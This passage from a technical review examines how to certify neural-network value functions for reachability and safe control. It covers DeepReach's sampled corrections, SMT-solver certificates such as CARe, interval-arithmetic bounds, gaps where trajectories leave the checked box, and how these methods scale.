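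The repeated runs also show why losses from different settings are hard to compare. As λ rose from 1 to 3, the training loss fell faster and ended lower. Solanki and colleagues attribute this to stronger contraction but caution that changing λ also changes the value being learned. With λ = 3 the value is at most a third as large, so the squared loss could be nine times smaller with no gain in relative accuracy. For systems with four and six state variables, they report only that the training loss and a separately computed differential-equation loss both decreased. Both losses are averages, and as the corridor example shows, a decrease in an average is little evidence that the signs are correct.

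The algorithm in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* stops training when the mean squared residual on a batch of sampled states falls below a tolerance. In the paper's point-mass experiment, each batch has 16,384 states. If batches of that size were drawn uniformly, about one in five would miss the corridor critic's faulty state, and the critic would pass with a residual of exactly zero. A batch that contained the faulty state once would have a mean squared residual of about 0.0002.

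The paper reports small errors against numerical solutions, but it shows them only in plots and does not state a maximum. The point-mass example cannot test whether the learned value has the right sign, because the controller can reach the target from everywhere and the value is negative at every state. For a simulated car that must avoid a disc, the plotted boundary of the unsafe set lies close to the reference, which is encouraging for a system with three state variables. But the exact value is zero at every safe state, so small errors determine where the learned boundary falls. The paper does not report how many states end up on the wrong side.

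### How far DeepReach had to be corrected

In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) test DeepReach's critic against actual failures instead of using the loss. They define a correction δ as the highest learned value among all starting states from which the network's own controller fails before the deadline. Every starting state with a learned value above δ is therefore safe under that controller. Because the test runs the learned controller, δ reflects errors in both the critic's values and the controller's actions.

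To estimate δ, Lin and Bansal drew 75,683 random states with critic values above the current estimate and simulated each one. If any failed, the highest critic value among the failures became the new estimate, and they repeated the process until no state in a batch failed. This usually took three or four rounds.

Their main example is a car with three state variables that moves at constant speed and must avoid a disc with a radius of 0.25 metres. After a deliberately short training run of 8,000 epochs, δ was 0.3728, meaning the critic had predicted a clearance of about 37 centimetres for a state from which its controller hit the disc. After 100,000 epochs, δ was −0.0016, so the critic slightly underestimated the clearance at the boundary. The second network also treated the heading as an angle that wraps around, so the improvement may not be due to longer training alone.

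The failures in the short run were concentrated near one heading, but the single correction lowered the critic's values everywhere. It therefore discarded many safe states at headings where the critic had been almost right. Lin and Bansal then trained another network on a million simulated states to predict where failures would occur. They split the states into ten groups by that network's output and corrected each group separately, which made the recovered safe set 35% larger. An average over all headings would not have shown how large the error was or where it occurred.

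The correction was largest for three cars that must avoid one another, a task with nine state variables in total, where it removed 26% of the learned safe set. It removed none for the well-trained single car and 10% for a version in which the car had to reach the disc instead. Lin and Bansal take this as a sign that the learned values are less accurate in higher dimensions, but three different tasks are too few to establish a trend. They also do not report the training losses next to the corrections.

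The correction they compute is not a true maximum either. Their theorem guarantees, with a probability of at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, that failure is unavoidable from at most 0.1% of the corrected safe set. In a further million random states from each corrected set, they found 3 failures for the short run, 32 for the well-trained car and 5 for the three cars. These rates are far below the 0.1% limit, but a controller that steers towards states whose values are overestimated could meet such failures more often than random sampling does.

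## From a certified residual to a guaranteed set

Sampling can miss a state where the residual is large. To guarantee that a set of states is safe, engineers need a proof that bounds the residual everywhere in a region and a theorem that turns this bound into a statement about the true value.

### Inside, outside and undecided

Suppose a proof shows that |V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ η at every state in a region, where V is the true value. If V̂(s) is above η, V(s) must be positive. If V̂(s) is below −η, V(s) must be negative. In between, either sign is possible. The true set therefore lies between an inner and an outer set:

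{V̂ > η} ⊆ {V > 0} ⊆ {V̂ > −η}.

The critic's value may be up to η closer to zero than the true value V, so the certificate is guaranteed to classify a state only if |V| exceeds 2η. For a car at 20 metres per second, the boundary between safe and doomed is 25 metres from the wall. With η = 1 metre, the certificate is guaranteed to classify the car as safe only when the car is more than 27 metres from the wall, and to reject it only when it is less than 23 metres away.

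The guarantee also depends on which value V is. If η bounds the distance to the discounted value V_γ, the certificate alone can prove states unsafe but never safe. V_1 never exceeds V_γ, so a negative V_γ implies a negative V_1, but discounting can make V_γ positive at a state where failure is unavoidable. If the worst moment always arrives within τ seconds, the threshold of Akametalu and colleagues guarantees safety wherever V̂ > η + L(1 − exp(−λτ)), where L is the largest possible margin.

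### Proving that no state violates the bound

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a formula with unknown real numbers and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. To certify that the residual is at most ε everywhere in the region, engineers ask the solver to find a state there with a residual above ε. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the bound holds.

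dReal, the solver behind the next two certificates, handles sines and exponentials as well as polynomials. It needs the trained network and its derivatives written out as one explicit formula. It then works through boxes of states. For each box, it computes an interval that is guaranteed to contain every value the residual takes there. If the whole interval is within the tolerance, dReal discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again.

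The expression x − x², for x between 0 and 1, shows why this can be slow. Its maximum is 0.25, and suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 0.3. Bounding the two terms separately over the whole range gives an interval from −1 to 1, whose upper bound is too high to prove this. On a piece from a to a + w, the upper bound is a + w − a², which is at most 0.25 + w, so pieces of width 0.05 are enough. Proving a limit of 0.26 takes pieces of width 0.01 near the peak.

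No algorithm can decide all formulas of this kind, so dReal works with a small tolerance δ. An "unsatisfiable" result means that the original formula has no solution, but a reported solution may satisfy only a version of the formula relaxed by δ, so a counterexample can be spurious.

A counterexample is a particular state, so engineers can draw extra samples around it, train the network further and run the solver again. They repeat this until the solver finds no counterexample or the network stops improving. The process is not guaranteed to produce a certificate.

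### CARe

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, applied this loop to networks like DeepReach, which work with a deadline T. Let ε₁ bound the network's error at the deadline, and ε₂ its violation of the differential equation at any earlier time. Their bound on the value error at time t is

ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

The bracketing argument for DeepReach gave the same bound with a single tolerance.

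Since only the worst violation counts, CARe trains on the batch average plus a fraction of the batch maximum. The fraction is 10% while training extends the time horizon backwards from the deadline, and 30% in the last phase. That phase ends only after the batch maximum has been below 95% of ε₂ in more than 1,000 checks.

The test system was a double integrator, a point whose state is its position and velocity and whose control is its acceleration. The network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons, the horizon was 1 second, and ε₂ was 95% of the total tolerance.

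| Total tolerance | Training before the check | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | certified |
| 0.27 | none | 22 s | counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | certified |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | certified |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 s | counterexample |

After the last counterexample, further training could not bring even the sampled loss below 0.2187, so the final certificate is the one at 0.243. Finding a counterexample took at most four minutes, while proving that none existed took up to an hour and a half. Each 10% cut in the certified tolerance doubled the solver time. Three runs are weak evidence of a trend, but if this one continued, halving the tolerance would take about 100 times as long, or six days.

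The certified set is also a loose bound on the set of states that the system can reach from a disc. The value starts as x₁² + x₂² − R², and a negative value means that a state is reachable. With R² = 0.5, as in the problem description, a shift of 0.243 would enlarge the starting disc's area by 49%. (A caption gives the radius as 0.25, in which case the area would grow almost fivefold.) Solanki and colleagues show only the outer set. A state is guaranteed to be in the inner set only if its true value is below −0.486, and with R² = 0.5 no value is below −0.5.

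### Certifying a value learned by reinforcement learning

In February 2026, Solanki and colleagues extended the method to the travel cost, a discounted sum that is negative exactly where the system can reach a target. They give two ways to bound the value error.

Route A bounds the one-step Bellman residual by ς, which gives the standard error bound of ς/(1 − γ). The solver must follow the system through a whole time step and needs a formula for the best control during that step. If the problem has a deadline, Route A also needs a bound on the error within one step of the deadline. The theorem omits this bound, although all earlier values depend on that last step.

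Route B bounds the violation of the differential equation by ε and the mismatch at the deadline by ε₀. The error is then at most the larger of ε/λ and ε₀. This route needs only the network's gradient at a single state. If the control enters the dynamics linearly, the best control lies at one end of its range, so the solver compares only two expressions.

The worked example uses Route B on the point mass, another double integrator, for which a violation of at most 0.1 gave a value error of at most 0.1 at λ = 1 per second. Accelerations lie between −1 and 1, and positions and velocities between −2.5 and 2.5. The cost is −0.5 at the centre of the target and rises to zero at its edge. The network has two hidden layers of 40 neurons. Its training loss gave equal weight to the temporal-difference error and the violation of the differential equation, so training also needed a model of the dynamics.

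A tolerance of 0.1 is coarse for values between −0.5 and 0, because even the constant function −0.25 violates the equation by at most 0.25.

The outer set, which contains every state where the critic's value is at most +0.1, is the whole box. The true value is never positive and the critic exceeds it by at most 0.1, so the critic is at most 0.1 everywhere. The same argument works for any η, so a tighter tolerance would not help. This kind of certificate can therefore never prove that the system is unable to reach the target, and if the target is a failure set, it cannot prove any state safe.

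The inner set carries information only about the near future. A state is sure to be included in it only if its true value is below −0.2. If the system needs t seconds to reach the target, the value's magnitude is at most 0.5·exp(−t), so t must be below ln 2.5, or about 0.9 seconds. The real limit is shorter, because the cost is close to zero just inside the target's edge. If the network's error is about 0.01, as the comparison with a numerical solution suggests, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1.5 seconds.

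Lowering the discount rate λ would help if the network could still meet the same tolerance on the Bellman residual. The error bound grows as 1/λ, but so does the largest possible value, and the limit becomes 0.9/λ seconds.

### Trajectories that leave the box

The solver checks a box, but the value inside the box can depend on what happens after a trajectory leaves it.

Suppose the car's margin is its distance from the wall, clipped at 50 metres, and the solver checks only positions from 60 to 200 metres and speeds up to 40 metres per second. The margin is 50 at every state in this box. The constant function V̂ = 50 therefore matches the margin at the deadline, and because its derivatives are zero, it satisfies CARe's equation exactly. Both tolerances are zero, so the bound gives a value error of zero. But a car 60 metres from the wall at 40 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop. With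 a deadline of 5 seconds, its true value is −40, yet the certificate classifies it as safe.

Route B fails on the same box. If the target is the area beyond the wall, the travel cost is zero throughout the box, and the zero function passes every check. But a fast car can reach the wall from there, so the true value of its state is negative.

Both proofs use a comparison principle, which applies to two functions that satisfy the same inequality in opposite directions. If the functions are in the right order at the deadline, they stay in that order at all earlier times. The order at the deadline is enough when the inequalities hold on the whole space, but on a box the functions must also be in order wherever trajectories leave through the sides. CARe states its theorem for the whole space, but its solver checks only a domain of interest. Route B does not require a check on the sides.

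Route A requires a region that the state cannot leave within one step under any control. No bounded region meets this condition for the double integrator, because full acceleration eventually exceeds any speed limit.

These gaps don't show that either computed set is wrong, and there are ways to close them. With a deadline, the bound holds at states from which no trajectory can leave the box in time. In the travel-cost example, a point that leaves through either end of the position range needs at least 2 seconds to reach the target, so its true value is between −0.068 and 0. If the solver also confirmed that the network's output there is between −0.1 and 0.032, the mismatch would be at most 0.1 and the bound would still hold on those sides. The sides where the velocity is at its limit need a separate check that neither the optimal control nor the critic's choice of control leads out of the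 box. That check would be worth making because some of the differences from the numerical solution are concentrated near the edge of the box.

Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, states the requirement explicitly for problems with a running cost and no discount. When estimating the cost of a fixed system, Liu assumes a region that trajectories cannot leave. If no such region is known, the set where V̂ ≤ c can be used instead, provided that it doesn't touch the edge of the checked region. The residual condition makes V̂ fall along every trajectory, so no trajectory can leave the set.

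Liu also explains why a uniform residual bound is not enough in such problems. In one example, the state decays towards the origin without reaching it, and the residual adds up to infinity along the way even though it is below δ everywhere, however small δ is. Liu therefore measures the residual relative to the running cost. If the residual is at most a fraction ε of that cost at every state, the critic is within a fraction ε of the true value, and its controller's total cost exceeds the optimal cost by at most a fraction 2ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.1, these limits are 10% and 22%.

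A relative bound would make the travel-cost certificate's outer set useful, because an error smaller than the value cannot change the value's sign. But the travel cost is zero outside the target, so such a bound would require the residual there to be exactly zero.

For a safety critic, a simpler repair is to count leaving the box as failure. Suppose that every state in the box with V̂(s) > 0 has an action whose next state s′ is also in the box and satisfies

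V̂(s) ≤ min{ l(s), V̂(s′) } + ε.

Under a controller that follows these actions, the critic's value falls by at most ε per step. After k steps the margin is still at least V̂(s₀) − (k + 1)ε, so every starting state with V̂(s₀) > (N + 1)ε is safe for N steps, and if ε = 0 it is safe forever. The test needs only one such action per state and has no discount bias. However, it certifies only a subset of the safe states, and it requires the undiscounted one-sided inequality, which is harder to satisfy than the discounted one.

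### One-sided certificates for random systems

The certificates that Gim and colleagues published in November 2026 include conditions on the sides of the box. Their value is the highest probability with which an adversarial disturbance can force a noisy system to be in a target at time T, whatever the controller does. High values mean danger, and passing through the target before T does not count. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, Gim and colleagues require the lower of their two bracketing functions to be at most 0 on the sides and the upper one to be at least 1. The two functions therefore bracket the value on the sides regardless of what happens outside the box.

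In the fully checked game with one state variable, the controller can push with a speed of up to 0.5 and the disturbance with up to 1.0. The horizon is 1, and the target runs from −0.5 to 0.5 inside a checked interval from −3.3 to 3.3. The lower network met its side condition without adjustment. The upper network fell short by less than 0.001, and adding 0.001 to it everywhere closed that gap without changing the violation of this undiscounted equation.

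Interval arithmetic, used instead of a solver, bounded the harmful violation of each function by 0.1. It always rounds outwards, so rounding errors cannot hide a violation. The calculation used 202,081 cells for one function and 239,406 for the other.

The certificate proves that the disturbance can force a probability of at least one half from states between −0.546 and 0.546, and that it cannot from states between 1.332 and 2.258 on either side of zero. So 17% of the interval is inside the set, 28% is outside, and 55% is undecided. More than half of the undecided part lies near the ends of the interval, where the upper function has to rise to 1.

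Better training would narrow this bracket only slightly. At x = 2.5 the two bounds are 0.83 apart, and the allowance for the residual accounts for 0.20 of that. Most of the rest comes from the side conditions and from smoothing the target's sharp edge.

### Verifying the set without the value

A filter needs a set that its backup controller can keep the system in, and engineers can verify that property without bounding the value error. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) do this in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*. With positive values meaning safe, they check that every state with V̂ ≥ 0 satisfies the safety constraint and that the next state under the backup controller also has V̂ ≥ 0. By induction, the backup controller then keeps the system safe forever from any of these states. Both conditions can hold even if the critic's values are far from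 V_γ or V_1, so no factor 1/(1 − γ) appears.

Each unit in the networks either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. For a fixed pattern of active units, each network is linear, and a mixed-integer program can search the patterns for a violation. This search is NP-hard, so it makes sense to call the verifier only when the critic is nearly ready.

An earlier method searched for violations by following gradients from individual points. It often missed whole regions of violations and so started the computationally demanding verification too soon. Clement and colleagues train an ensemble of decision trees to map where violations are likely, draw samples from those regions and check each one exactly before training on it. Certification took less time on all five of their benchmarks, and the certified regions were generally larger.

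Their proof applies to a neural network model of the dynamics, and it carries over to the real machine only if the model is exact throughout the certified set, as their proposition assumes. If the model's predicted next state can be off by up to d, and V̂ changes by at most K per unit of distance, it would be enough to verify V̂ ≥ K·d at the predicted next state instead of V̂ ≥ 0. The filter had no safety violations on a small physical race car on a new track, which is encouraging, but the proof doesn't cover that result. The method also gives no outer set, so it cannot show how many safe states the certified set leaves out.

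### How far the proofs reach

The certified networks are tiny.

| Certificate | State variables | Network | Certified violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARe | 2, plus time | 16 neurons | 0.243 in total |
| Solanki and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 80 neurons | 0.1 |
| Gim and colleagues | 1, plus time | 3,297 parameters per function | 0.1 |

The DeepReach networks that Lin and Bansal corrected have three layers of 512 neurons, or more than half a million parameters. Each additional neuron lengthens the solver's formula, which Solanki and colleagues say is what limits CARe in practice.

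The number of state variables is a separate obstacle. The lower function of Gim and colleagues needed about 200,000 cells for one state variable and time, or roughly 450 along each axis. At the same resolution, three state variables and time would need about 4·10¹⁰ cells, and ten would need about 10²⁹. Adapting the cell sizes to the function can reduce these numbers.

Sampling avoids both limits. The number of simulations that Lin and Bansal need is

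N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

where ε is the allowed share of unsafe states in the corrected set and β the probability that the guarantee fails. Neither the size of the network nor the number of state variables appears in the formula. At ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, it gives the same 75,683 simulations per batch for one car, for three cars and for a landing rocket with six state variables. Each simulation follows the system wherever it goes, so the sides of a box cause no difficulty either.

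Lowering β to 10⁻³² for higher confidence only doubles N. Guaranteeing a very small share of unsafe states takes far more simulations. Lowering ε to one in a billion would take about 76 billion, and even that would not rule out unsafe states.

Sampling residuals instead of whole trajectories would give a much weaker guarantee. Even if 75,683 random states all had residuals below ε, up to 0.1% of all states could still have larger ones, and in the corridor a single such state was enough to give thousands of others values with the wrong sign. Simulating a trajectory tests the outcome directly, so it reveals a mistake near the point of failure from any starting state where that mistake leads to a crash.
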